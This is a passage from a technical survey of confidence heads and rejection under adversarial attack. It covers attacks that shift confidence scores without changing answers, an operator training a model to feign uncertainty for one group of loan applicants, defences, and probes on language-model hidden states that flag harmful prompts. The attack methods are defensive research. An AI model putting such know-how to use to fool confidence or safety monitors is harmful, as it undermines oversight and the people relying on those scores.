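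Hidden states can vary a lot without changing the answer. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that less than 1% of the attack's movement of the hidden states, by squared length, was in the eight directions most closely tied to the choice of answer. Differences between hidden states that give the same answer can help a head beat softmax confidence, but they also let an attacker change the head's score without changing the answer.

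A head that shares no features with the answering model is harder to attack. The researchers gave the image, question and answer to a separately trained second model and asked it to judge the answer. The table shows the second model's AUROC, averaged over 12 pairings of models and datasets.

| Attacker's access to the second model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| None (only the answering model attacked) | 0.571 |
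| Can query its score | 0.480 |
| Full access to its gradients | 0.287 |

On the same images, the second model's score had an AUROC of 0.571, while a score read from inside the answering model had fallen to about 0.05. Using separate features gave protection against an attacker who could not access them. On clean images, however, the second model's score was weaker than the answering model's own scores, which typically had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.83.

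Long answers also made the attack harder. With answers of up to about 90 tokens, only 3% of the attack's steps left the text unchanged. The AUROCs of the two heads on InternVL and LLaVA fell only from 0.62–0.70 to 0.58–0.62. Those of the heads on Gemma and Molmo still fell to 0.38–0.43, and none of the properties the researchers examined explains the difference.

The attack requires the answering model's gradients and a separate computation for each image, and its perturbations rarely work on other models. Openly published models are the most exposed, because anyone can compute their gradients. Saving the image as a low-quality JPEG shrank the range over which the attacker could move the score by a quarter to two thirds.

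Similar attacks work on other kinds of input. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) adapts underconfidence and overconfidence attacks to networks that classify graph nodes, where the attacker changes the links between nodes instead of pixel values. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) alters questions to language models that state their confidence in words. In one comparison of four prompting methods, the attack raised the ECE of the best-calibrated method from 0.22 to 0.30. The ECE of plain prompting was already 0.47 and hardly changed. Confidence fell most on questions where the attack also changed the answer, so these results only partly concern attacks that leave the answer unchanged.

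### When the operator feigns uncertainty

Unlike an outside attacker, who has to alter inputs, the company that runs a model can alter the model itself. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, consider a lender that wants to turn away a certain group without openly refusing them. The lender trains its model to give low confidence for these applicants, then sends them through a long review that appears to be a precaution.

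Their training method, Mirage, uses the ordinary loss for everyone outside the targeted group. Inside the group, it trains the class probabilities towards

$$t_k = \begin{cases} b + \dfrac{1-b}{K} & \text{if } k = y \\[6pt] \dfrac{1-b}{K} & \text{if } k \ne y \end{cases}$$

where $b$ is a small number that keeps the correct class slightly ahead. With two classes and $b = 0.2$, the correct class gets 0.6 and the other gets 0.4, so a threshold of 0.7 rejects the applicant even though the model's answer is right.

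In a test on loan data, the manipulation targeted people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements. Accuracy within this group was 93.6% before the manipulation and 93.7% after, so an audit of accuracy would not detect it. Mirage acts on softmax confidence. The manipulation would be even easier with a separate confidence head, because the operator could train the head to give one group low scores without changing the classifier.

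Checking calibration exposes the manipulation, since answers with a confidence of 0.6 should not be right 94% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit that sorts the model's answers on a reference dataset into confidence bins and checks that the gap between confidence and accuracy stays below a set limit in every bin. The company won't want to hand over its model, so the audit uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. The company commits to one model and proves that the scores come from it, and the auditor learns only whether the model passed.

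On CIFAR-100, where the researchers targeted pictures of willow trees, the gap in the affected bin was 0.58. The overall ECE rose from 0.066 to 0.182, but willows make up only 1% of the images, and changing the scores of 1% of a dataset can change its ECE by at most 0.02. Most of the rise must therefore have come from other images, whose scores the extra training probably disturbed. A more careful operator might avoid that side effect, so checking individual bins matters more than checking the overall ECE.

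On the loan data, the gap in the affected bin was only 0.11, probably because the bin also contained applicants for whom the model's uncertainty was genuine. A larger $b$ makes the manipulation harder to detect but less useful to the operator, because the targeted group's scores overlap more with everyone else's.

The reference data must include enough people from the targeted group, and an auditor who doesn't know which group to suspect may not collect them. A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent, since a model trained in good faith can also be badly calibrated. The time an audit takes depends on the size of the model. Each loan application took 0.42 seconds to check, but each face photograph in another test took 333 seconds, so an audit with 1,000 photographs would run for almost four days.

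## Training a head to withstand attack

Adversarial training is the standard way to protect a classifier's labels, but researchers disagree about whether it also protects its confidence scores. Galil and El-Yaniv found that it gave no significant protection against their ACE attack. Ledda and colleagues concluded that existing adversarially trained models resist attacks on uncertainty and need no special defence. The two groups tested different models with different attacks and measured different things.

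### What adversarial training does to softmax confidence

Galil and El-Yaniv tested one adversarially trained network, an EfficientNetB0 trained on ImageNet with AdvProp. AdvProp uses perturbed images mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary ones, so the network is not a typical robust model. The table shows its AURC, multiplied by 1,000, under the white-box attack.

| Size of perturbation ε | Ordinary training | AdvProp |
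|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.1 | 73.4 |
| 0.00005 | 81.0 | 78.5 |
| 0.0005 | 291.5 | 144.7 |
| 0.005 | 553.3 | 569.9 |

AdvProp helped a good deal at ε = 0.0005. A random ranking would have an AURC of about 223 for the ordinary network and 234 for the AdvProp network, so the attack made the ordinary network's scores worse than chance but left the AdvProp network's better than chance. The benefit was gone at ε = 0.005. The black-box attack shows the same pattern at larger perturbations, with AURCs of 185 for the ordinary network and 127 for the AdvProp network at ε = 0.005, but 301 and 296 at ε = 0.05. Adversarial training of this kind seems to make the attacker use a larger perturbation, which can still be too small to see.

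Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that the training concentrates on perturbations large enough to change a label. They suggest training on ACE's own perturbations, or on perturbations of several smaller sizes.

Ledda and colleagues tested 23 classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of adversarially trained models. They used one attack to make the class probabilities as concentrated as possible and another to make them as even as possible, each with 150 gradient steps. They measured the entropy after each attack and called the difference the uncertainty span. They limited perturbations to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, which is about three times the largest perturbation in the table above. Unlike ACE, both attacks could change the predicted label.

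The average span on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, excluding one model whose design makes gradient attacks unreliable. Entropy over ten classes ranges from 0 to 2.30, so the attacker controlled 15% to 40% of the full range. On ImageNet, the spans were 20% to 33% of the range. The results tables include no undefended classifier, so they don't show how much of the resistance comes from adversarial training.

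A narrow span also doesn't prove that a score is useful, because a model that gave every image the same entropy would have a span of zero. The CIFAR-10 model with the narrowest reliable span was underconfident by 39 percentage points on clean images.

Ledda and colleagues have an explanation for this underconfidence. Suppose there are two classes, an image belongs to the first with probability $z$, and an attacker can lower the probability that the model gives to either class by $\beta$. If the model gives the first class probability $\alpha$, its average loss under attack is

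$$-z\ln(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\ln(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best output is 0.74. It is lower than $z$ because a confident answer incurs too large a loss when the attack succeeds. The derivation treats $\beta$ as fixed and covers only two classes, but 21 of the 23 models were underconfident on clean images, as it predicts.

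An experiment by Ledda and colleagues comes closer to testing ranking. They mixed CIFAR-10 test images with CIFAR-100 images from unfamiliar classes and attacked only the unfamiliar ones, to make them look familiar. Before the attack, the AUROC for telling the two apart was between 0.82 and 0.84 for all six models. At an attack strength of 8/255, it fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of them and to 0.35 for the sixth.

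The two sets of results are compatible because adversarial training limits how much a perturbation of a given size can change the confidence, but an attacker can reverse a ranking with only a small change.

### Rectified confidence

A head could add protection if it also learned from perturbed images. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, began by measuring how much rejecting answers could improve accuracy. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with ten gradient steps at ε = 8/255, which left it 53.6% accurate. They rejected the answers with the lowest softmax confidence, using a threshold that rejected at most 5% of the correct answers. Accuracy on the accepted answers rose only to 57.2%. Rejecting by the probability the classifier gave the true class, which requires knowing the label, would have raised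 it to 88.8%.

ConfidNet predicts the true class probability from scratch. The head that Pang and colleagues built predicts only a correction to the softmax confidence. If $m$ is the softmax confidence and $a$ the head's output, between 0 and 1, the rectified confidence is

$$r = m \cdot a$$

The training loss is cross-entropy with the true class probability $p_y$ as a soft label:

$$L_{\text{RR}} = -p_y \ln r - (1-p_y)\ln(1-r)$$

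For a single example this is lowest at $r = p_y$, which requires $a = p_y/m$. If the classifier is right, $p_y$ equals $m$ and the head should output 1. If the classifier gives 0.7 to a wrong class and 0.2 to the correct one, the head should output 0.29, which lowers the confidence from 0.7 to 0.2.

Pang and colleagues argue that a correction is easier to learn than the whole probability, and that it keeps the head and the classifier from competing for the encoder's capacity. Any advantage has to come from easier training, because the product does not change what an ideal head would output. For inputs with the same features, the best $r$ is the average true class probability, as it is for ConfidNet. That average never exceeds $m$, so a product with $a \le 1$ can always reach it.

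The head has one hidden layer and trains together with the classifier. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Perturb the images with ten gradient steps that raise the classification loss.
2. Run the perturbed images through the encoder, and compute the class probabilities and the head's output.
3. Add $L_{\text{RR}}$ to the classification loss, with equal weight.
4. Update the encoder, the class layers and the head.

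Because both $p_y$ and $m$ come from the classifier, training on the sum in step 3 could lower $L_{\text{RR}}$ by changing the true class probability $p_y$ to fit the head, when the head is supposed to adapt to $p_y$. Pang and colleagues therefore stop the gradient at $p_y$, which makes the update treat it as a constant. They also stop the gradient at $m$ whenever the classifier is right, so that $L_{\text{RR}}$ does not push up the confidence of answers that are already correct.

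The head's loss still trains the classifier through one path. When the classifier is wrong and $r$ is too high, the loss can reduce $r$ by lowering the softmax confidence as well as the head's output. This affects how the results should be interpreted.

The perturbations in step 1 target only the classifier. Pang and colleagues note that the attack could also target the head, but the basic method never trains the head against attacks on its own score.

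### When the scores are sure to separate

When the true class probability is between $1/K$ and 1/2, the classifier's answer can be right or wrong. Pang and colleagues remove this ambiguity by thresholding both the softmax confidence and the true class probability.

**Lemma.** When an answer's softmax confidence is above 1/2, its true class probability is above 1/2 if the answer is right and below 1/2 if it is wrong.

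*Proof.* If the answer is right, $p_y = m > 1/2$. If it is wrong, the correct class shares the remaining probability with any other classes, so $p_y \le 1 - m < 1/2$.

In practice the head supplies only an estimate. Let $a^* = p_y/m$ be the ideal output. The head has error $\xi$ on an input, with $0 \le \xi < 1$, if at least one of these bounds holds:

$$|a - a^*| \le \frac{\xi}{2} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \left|\ln\frac{a}{a^*}\right| \le \ln\frac{2}{2-\xi}$$

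**Theorem.** Suppose an answer has softmax confidence above $1/(2-\xi)$ and the head has error $\xi$ on it. Then the answer's rectified confidence is above 1/2 if it is right and below 1/2 if it is wrong.

*Proof.* For a right answer $a^* = 1$, and either bound gives $a \ge (2-\xi)/2$. Multiplying by $m > 1/(2-\xi)$ gives $r > 1/2$.

For a wrong answer under the first bound, $r = ma \le p_y + m\xi/2$. Since $p_y \le 1-m$,

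$$r \le 1 - m\,\frac{2-\xi}{2} < 1 - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Under the second bound, $r \le 2p_y/(2-\xi)$. Because $p_y < 1 - 1/(2-\xi)$,

$$r < \frac{2(1-\xi)}{(2-\xi)^2} \le \frac{1}{2}$$

The last step holds because $(2-\xi)^2 = 4(1-\xi) + \xi^2$.

For $\xi = 0.1$, the softmax confidence has to exceed 1/1.9, or 0.526. At a softmax confidence of 0.6, a right answer gets a rectified confidence of at least 0.57, and under the first bound a wrong answer gets at most 0.43. The threshold is higher for a worse head, rising to 0.667 for $\xi = 0.5$ and 0.909 for $\xi = 0.9$.

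The theorem applies whatever caused the error, so it covers adversarial inputs as well as clean ones. But it assumes that the head is accurate on those inputs, and an attacker who knows about the head will look for inputs on which it isn't. The assumption is nearly as strong as the conclusion. Above the threshold, the ideal output is 1 for a right answer and less than $1-\xi$ for a wrong one. A head within $\xi/2$ of the ideal therefore puts right and wrong answers on opposite sides of $1-\xi/2$, even without multiplying by the softmax confidence.

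A user also cannot check the condition, because computing $\xi$ requires the true label. Pang and colleagues reply that the mechanism still works across a population of inputs. With a softmax threshold of 0.8, for example, the theorem covers every accepted input on which the head's error is below 0.75, even if nobody can identify those inputs. They report that only about half of the adversarial inputs meet the conditions. They also found it hard to control how many correct predictions the pair of thresholds rejects, so their main comparisons use a single threshold on the rectified confidence.

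### How much the head adds

The main test used CIFAR-10 and a stronger attack on the label, with 100 gradient steps, ten random restarts and ε = 8/255. The thresholds again rejected at most 5% of correct answers. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under perturbation.

| Training method | Accuracy on accepted inputs, softmax | Accuracy on accepted inputs, rectified | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, rectified |
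|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 57.30% | 58.21% | 0.768 | 0.776 |
| TRADES | 57.62% | 58.52% | 0.774 | 0.786 |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 51.68% | 53.89% | 0.637 | 0.662 |

With standard adversarial training, rectified confidence avoids about nine errors per 1,000 accepted answers, a small gain. Each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about half a percentage point, and the table gives no spread over repeated training runs. Rectified confidence also did better on clean images, at 16/255 and under a different kind of bound, for all three training methods, so the direction of the gain is at least consistent. But more than 40% of accepted answers were still wrong, and the gain closed little of the gap to the 88.8% accuracy that the true class probability allowed in the earlier test.

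Other learned scores did worse. A SelectiveNet trained adversarially on the same data had an AUROC of 0.730, below that of plain softmax confidence.

In an ablation with a ten-step attack, using the head's output alone in the loss and as the score gave 56.97% accuracy on accepted inputs. Putting softmax confidence in the loss with no head gave 57.42%, and using the product of the head's output and softmax confidence gave 58.39%. The head therefore improved on softmax confidence only when the two were multiplied.

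The same table has a row labelled "RR (Con.)" at 58.49%, slightly above the product. The caption doesn't define it, but it seems to be the softmax confidence of the network trained with the rectified loss. If so, the head helped during training but added nothing afterwards. The open gradient path would explain this, because it lets the loss directly lower the softmax confidence of wrong answers. This result would also match the finding in *Towards Better Selective Classification* that SelectiveNet's softmax confidence works better than its selection head for selecting answers.

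Pang and colleagues also varied the temperature $\tau$, which divides the class scores inside the head's loss. Lowering $\tau$ below 1 pushes the true class probability towards 1 when the classifier is right and towards 0 when it is wrong, so the head's target approaches the correctness target.

| Temperature | Accepted accuracy, clean | Accepted accuracy, attacked | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
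| 1 | 86.91% | 58.39% | 0.776 |
| 1/2 | 86.86% | 59.11% | 0.770 |
| 1/4 | 86.62% | 60.63% | 0.762 |
| 1/8 | 85.18% | 61.12% | 0.741 |
| 1/16 | 80.22% | 55.15% | 0.740 |

Lowering the temperature to 1/8 added 2.7 points of accuracy under attack, three times the gain from rectification, but it made the ranking worse. The classifier trains with the head, so some of the extra accuracy may come from changes in the classifier's answers.

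### Attacks aimed at both outputs

The attacks so far were designed only to change the label. Pang and colleagues tested adaptive attacks that combined a loss targeting the label or the softmax confidence with one targeting the rectified confidence. They tried five combinations with a range of weights, and ran each attack for 500 steps with ten restarts. They report that their method still did better than the baselines.

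They also searched for the smallest perturbation that both changes the label and pushes the score above its median on the training set. On CIFAR-10 this took 38.6/255 for rectified confidence and 30.5/255 for SelectiveNet, while changing the label alone took about 15/255 for either. Using the median as the threshold favours the defence, because it would reject about half of the training images. A system that keeps 95% of its right answers needs a much lower threshold, which a smaller perturbation could reach. The comparison also leaves out softmax confidence.

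The paper's best figure by far is for AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, under which accuracy rose from 48.6% to 84.3% after rejection. This test made rejection easier, because AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to change the label. The right answers therefore came from clean images and the wrong ones from perturbed images, which are easier to tell apart than right and wrong answers on images that are all perturbed. AutoAttack also doesn't target the head.

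In an independent test, *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) found no advantage for rectified confidence. It tested several defences against a set of adaptive attacks and counted an image as a failure if any attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, rectified confidence failed on 51.2% of images and the softmax confidence of an adversarially trained classifier on 50.0%. Softmax was also slightly ahead on SVHN (53.9% against 55.2%) and MNIST (8.4% against 8.8%). Each test used 1,000 images, so these differences are too small to show that the head does harm, but the results suggest that the one-point gain disappears under strong enough attacks.

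### Why rejection is no shortcut

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that the difficulty of spotting a perturbed input is closely tied to the difficulty of classifying it correctly.

Call a classifier with a reject option robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on an image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either rejects it or labels it correctly. From such a system one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$:

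1. Run the system on the input $\hat x$, which an attacker may have perturbed. If it answers, return that answer.
2. If it rejects, search the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.

Suppose $\hat x$ lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of the clean image $x$. The search must succeed, because $x$ is close enough and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is within $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ of $x$, so the system labels it correctly. The same argument shows that any answer the system gives in the first step is correct.

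The search is too slow to be practical for a neural network, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that data limits the robustness of current classifiers more than computing power does. A claim of 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255 should therefore be as surprising as a claim of 90% without rejection at 4/255. The best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without outside data reached about 79% at that smaller radius.

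Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known one. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75%, while the best classifier reached 30% under a perturbation bound half as large. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that weren't adapted to them, and later work broke many of them.

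A confidence head with a threshold is a reject option, so the theorem applies to it. Rectified confidence withstood attack on 48.8% of images in the independent test, which is well below 79%, so it passes the check.

The theorem leaves room for improvement because the construction also works in reverse. Take a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$, and reject $\hat x$ if any image within $\varepsilon/2$ of it gets a different label. If $\hat x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, some image between them is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both, and the classifier labels that image correctly. If the classifier mislabels $\hat x$, the two labels differ and the system rejects $\hat x$. A classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 would thus give 79% with rejection at 8/255, where Pang and colleagues put the best classifiers at about 67%. However, the system also rejects clean images near a class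 boundary.

Pang and colleagues answer that their head has an easier task than a robust classifier. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into 20 bins of width 0.05. A head that picks the bin containing the ideal output is within 0.05 of it, which means $\xi = 0.1$. They treat this as a 20-class problem, which should be harder than CIFAR-10 and easier than CIFAR-100. A model that is 90% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 70% accurate on CIFAR-100 would then meet the condition on 70% to 90% of test inputs.

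The theorem still applies despite this reply. The 70% and 90% are accuracies without an attacker, and the number of bins is little guide to how hard it is to stay in the right one under attack. For accuracy under attack, Pang and colleagues themselves point to classifiers with proven robustness as a guide, and the CIFAR-10 record that Tramèr cites for those is 39% at 4/255. If a head did keep its error below $\xi$ everywhere around a confidently classified image, the whole system would be robust there by the separability theorem, and the reduction would turn it into a robust classifier.

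### Defences without a separate head

If softmax confidence does about as well as a head under attack, one can also train the class probabilities to support rejection. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) train the classifier to become less confident as a perturbation grows. Ordinary adversarial training only trains the classifier to be correct and confident for perturbations up to a size limit, and they found that adversarial examples often lie just beyond that limit.

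Half of each batch is clean. For the other half, an attack raises the probability of any wrong class as far as it can, and the training target for the probabilities is

$$t_k = \lambda\, y_k + \frac{1-\lambda}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With ten classes, a perturbation of a tenth of the bound gives the correct class a target of 0.41. At half the bound the target is already almost even, at 0.101. The hope is that the network will stay unsure beyond the bound and under kinds of perturbation that it never saw.

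The table gives the error rate on accepted CIFAR-10 images under attack, with thresholds that reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. Training for both methods used only the first attack, with half the images clean and half perturbed.

| Attack | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| Largest change per pixel value, 0.03 (used in training) | 62.7% | 68.4% |
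| Largest change per pixel value, 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Euclidean length of the change, 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Sum of all changes, 24 | 98.4% | 58.8% |

The method was slightly worse on the attack used in training, but much better on clean images and on the last two attacks. It is also harder to test. On SVHN, the error rate was 23.6% under the most effective single attack run, but 39.1% when the worst result for each image was taken over all 84 runs, so testing with any single run would have greatly overstated the strength of the defence.

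Chen and colleagues object that such tests treat rejection of a perturbed image as harmless. An attacker who makes a self-driving car reject a traffic sign by changing it imperceptibly does damage even if the car never misreads the sign. On MNIST, they made the confidence-calibrated classifier reject 99.3% of the test images with changes of at most 0.02, well below the full bound of 0.4.

Chen and colleagues' own defence uses an adversarially trained classifier. For each input, it runs a short gradient attack against the classifier's answer and rejects the input if the answer changes. This is the reverse construction from Tramèr's work, with ten gradient steps in place of an exhaustive search. The radius is also smaller, at 0.0055 (about 1.4/255), because Chen and colleagues chose it to reject only about 5% of correct answers on clean images.

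This defence is hard to attack because its output depends on the result of another attack and has no simple gradient. Chen and colleagues approximated the gradient and searched for images that the classifier mislabels with high confidence both before and after the defence's own perturbation. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images on which at least one attack succeeded. In the middle column, an attack also succeeds if it forces a rejection with a change of up to a tenth of the bound.

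| Defence | 8/255 | 8/255, small changes must not cause rejection | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with softmax confidence | 50.0% | 50.1% | 89.5% |
| Rectified confidence | 51.2% | 51.3% | 88.7% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 72.3% | 100.0% | 91.2% |
| Adversarial training with consistent prediction | 43.3% | 43.3% | 82.9% |

On the same kind of classifier, consistent prediction lowered the failure rate by nearly seven points compared with softmax confidence. That is a much larger improvement than any adversarially trained head achieved in these tests, but consistent prediction requires computing ten extra gradients for every input.

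The result depends on the penalty for rejection. On MNIST, where even large perturbations are fairly easy to classify, Chen and colleagues also tried a penalty that shrinks gradually as the perturbation grows. With the slower-shrinking version, consistent prediction did worse than softmax confidence, with a loss of 0.133 compared with 0.097, because the consistency check tended to reject heavily perturbed images that the classifier could have labelled correctly.

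## Simple heads against complex heads

The smallest confidence head is a single linear unit, which multiplies each feature by a weight, sums the results and applies a sigmoid. The largest heads include their own encoder. A larger head can learn more complicated patterns in the features, but it can also memorise the few classifier errors in its training data, and a small change to the input may change its output more than it would a smaller head's.

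### The range of designs

The table counts the parameters of four heads for a classifier with 512 features.

| Head | Parameters |
|---|---|
| One linear unit | 513 |
| One hidden layer of 256 units | 132,097 |
| Five layers, with 400 units in each hidden layer | 686,801 |
| The same five layers with their own ResNet-18 encoder | about 11.9 million |

The linear unit has one weight per feature plus an offset. Pang and colleagues used the head with 256 hidden units for rectified confidence. Adding this head to a ResNet-18 classifier increased the size of the saved model from 44.74 to 45.27 megabytes, and the time for one pass of adversarial training from 316 to 320 seconds.

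The five-layer head comes from ConfidNet. Corbière and colleagues report that the head with its own encoder detected errors better than an ensemble of two classifiers, which takes about as much compute to run.

### Training and memorisation

A linear head on frozen features is easy to train. Treat the offset as the weight on an extra feature that always equals 1. With cross-entropy and any targets between 0 and 1, the second derivative of the loss along a direction $d$ in the space of weights is

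$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i(1-s_i)\,(d\cdot z_i)^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

The loss is therefore convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a minimum worse than the best one. A small penalty on the size of the weights makes the best head unique, so repeated runs on the same data end at the same head. This holds whether the target is correctness or the true class probability.

Squared error, the loss ConfidNet uses, is not convex in the head's raw output $h$. Suppose the target is 0 and $h$ is 5, a confidence of 0.993. The slope of the squared error with respect to $h$ is only 0.013, while the slope of the cross-entropy is 0.993. A head trained with squared error therefore learns very little from its worst mistakes. The rectified product, which Pang and colleagues chose to make the learning task easier, also loses convexity.

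Adding hidden layers to a head also makes its training problem non-convex. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) names this as a drawback of deeper probes (probes are small networks trained to read information from a larger model's features). Most neural networks train well without convexity, though, so memorisation is probably the more serious problem.

With 512 features, a linear head can fit any set of right-or-wrong labels on up to 513 examples, as long as the examples don't line up by coincidence. It generally can't do this for thousands of examples. A network with just three hidden units can memorise far more. Choose weights $v$ and an offset $b$ so that $u = v\cdot z + b$ is zero on every error, which is possible for up to 512 errors. Barring coincidences, $u$ is not exactly zero for any correct prediction. Now take

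$$g(u) = \max(0,\,u+\kappa) - 2\max(0,\,u) + \max(0,\,u-\kappa)$$

This function equals $\kappa$ at $u = 0$ and is zero wherever $|u| \ge \kappa$. If $\kappa$ is small enough, $g$ is positive on the errors and zero on every correct prediction. About 1,500 parameters can therefore memorise 512 errors among any number of correct predictions.

A head that only memorises its training examples would be useless on new inputs. Ordinary training may never produce such a head, and penalties on large weights make it less likely, but memorisation is still possible when the classifier makes only a few hundred errors. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) notes that researchers have favoured linear probes partly because they seem less likely to memorise, although others dispute this.

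### What a larger head gains

Corbière and colleagues varied ConfidNet's depth on SVHN, with 400 units per layer. The head needed three layers to beat softmax confidence, and adding more didn't change its performance. This is evidence against very small heads, but only on one dataset and with squared error. It doesn't show how a linear head trained with cross-entropy would have done.

They also measured how much the head gains from having its own fine-tuned encoder. The table gives average precision on errors, in percent, from the 2019 paper and the later journal version. The MNIST classifier is the small convolutional one.

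| Test | Softmax | Head on frozen encoder | Head with own encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2019 | 35.05 | 43.94 | 45.89 |
| MNIST, journal | 36.08 | 44.54 | 45.45 |
| CIFAR-100, 2019 | 71.99 | 72.68 | 73.68 |
| CIFAR-100, journal | 71.30 | 71.30 | 73.55 |

The head on the frozen encoder accounts for most of the gain on MNIST. On CIFAR-100, the new encoder accounts for more than half of the gain in the 2019 paper and all of it in the journal version. The journal version's extra 0.9 points on MNIST are small compared with the 3.75-point spread between runs.

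Giving the head a wider view of the image can also help. For road scenes, Corbière and colleagues built a head that uses the area around each pixel at several scales, and they used its scores to choose which predicted labels to retrain a segmentation network on. The overlap between the retrained network's regions and the true ones averaged 48.5%, compared with 47.6% when the ordinary head's scores were used.

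A larger comparison of head designs comes from a different prediction task. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, trained heads on the hidden states of four frozen language models to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their own design adds powers of weighted sums to the linear score:

$$h(z) = w_0 + w\cdot z + \sum_{k=2}^{5}\sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r}\cdot z)^k$$

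The terms with $k=2$ capture how pairs of features act together, and higher powers capture larger groups. Training adds one power at a time and freezes the earlier ones, so the first stage is an ordinary linear head. At inference, the head can stop after the linear part if the score is clear and compute the rest only for doubtful prompts. Stopping early in this way gave nearly the accuracy of the full polynomial with little more computation than the linear head.

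The table gives F1 scores in percent. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The networks and polynomials have about the same number of parameters.

| Language model | Linear, validation | Network, validation | Polynomial, validation | Linear, test | Network, test | Polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.83 | 98.31 | 98.34 | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
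| Qwen3 30B | 95.77 | 97.57 | 97.62 | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 98.21 | 98.13 | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.10 | 97.12 | 97.18 | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

On validation prompts, which come from the same collection as the training prompts, both complex heads beat the linear one by an average of 1.3 points. On the separate test set, the average advantage shrank to 0.5 points for the network and 0.9 for the polynomial, and it nearly disappeared on Qwen. The complex heads seem to have used some of their extra capacity to learn patterns specific to the training collection. The test set has only about 1,700 prompts, so a half-point gap on one model could be due to chance.

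These heads trained on about 69,000 labelled prompts, far more than the number of errors most confidence heads have to train on. Oldfield and colleagues did not test small datasets, where they expect both polynomials and networks to need stronger protection against overfitting.

Work on other probing tasks shows a similar pattern. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, probes with hidden layers did better than linear ones, but two hidden layers were only negligibly different from one. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) estimated how much information about words different methods could extract from a model's layers. A probe with 1,000 hidden units extracted more than a linear one, and fine-tuning the model extracted the most.

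### How far a small change can move the score

Suppose an attacker can change the features by some $\Delta$ of length at most $r$. For a linear head $h(z) = w\cdot z + b$,

$$|h(z+\Delta) - h(z)| = |w\cdot\Delta| \le r\,\|w\|$$

The change reaches this limit when $\Delta$ points along $w$ or directly against it. If $r = 0.5$ and $\|w\| = 2$, the raw output can fall by up to 1. A fall from 2 to 1 lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.73.

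For a network with several layers, define the norm $\|W\|$ of a layer as the largest factor by which its weight matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, never moves two values further apart. A change therefore grows by at most $\|W_1\|$ in the first layer, $\|W_2\|$ in the second, and so on:

$$|h(z+\Delta) - h(z)| \le r\,\|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_L\|$$

With two layers of norm 3 and $r = 0.5$, the limit is 4.5, which would take a confidence of 0.88 down to 0.08.

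The actual change may be much smaller than the bound. To reach the bound, the first layer must map the direction it stretches most onto the direction the second layer stretches most, and ReLU must not block it. For example, a head's first layer might multiply one feature by 3 and another by 1/3, and its second layer might multiply the results by 1/3 and 3 and add them. Both layers have norms of about 3, but the factors cancel. For positive features, the output is the sum of the two, which can change by at most $0.5\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. Confidence then falls only to 0.78, a smaller drop than with the linear head above. A large bound allows a large change but does not guarantee one, and depth alone does not make a head fragile.

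The polynomial head has no fixed limit of this kind, because its slope depends on the features. Doubling $u\cdot z$ multiplies the slope of a fifth-power term by 16.

Comparing these limits between heads can also mislead, because the scale of the output matters. Dividing a head's raw output by 2 halves its sensitivity, but it also halves the gap between right and wrong answers. If a right answer has raw output $h_1$ and a wrong one has a lower output $h_2$, an attacker who can change both can reverse their order as soon as

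$$r > \frac{h_1-h_2}{2\,\|w\|}$$

For outputs of 2 and 0 and $\|w\| = 2$, any $r$ above 0.5 is enough. Rescaling the head does not change this threshold, so a fair comparison measures each head's sensitivity relative to the gaps between its own scores.

### Moving the confidence with the class scores fixed

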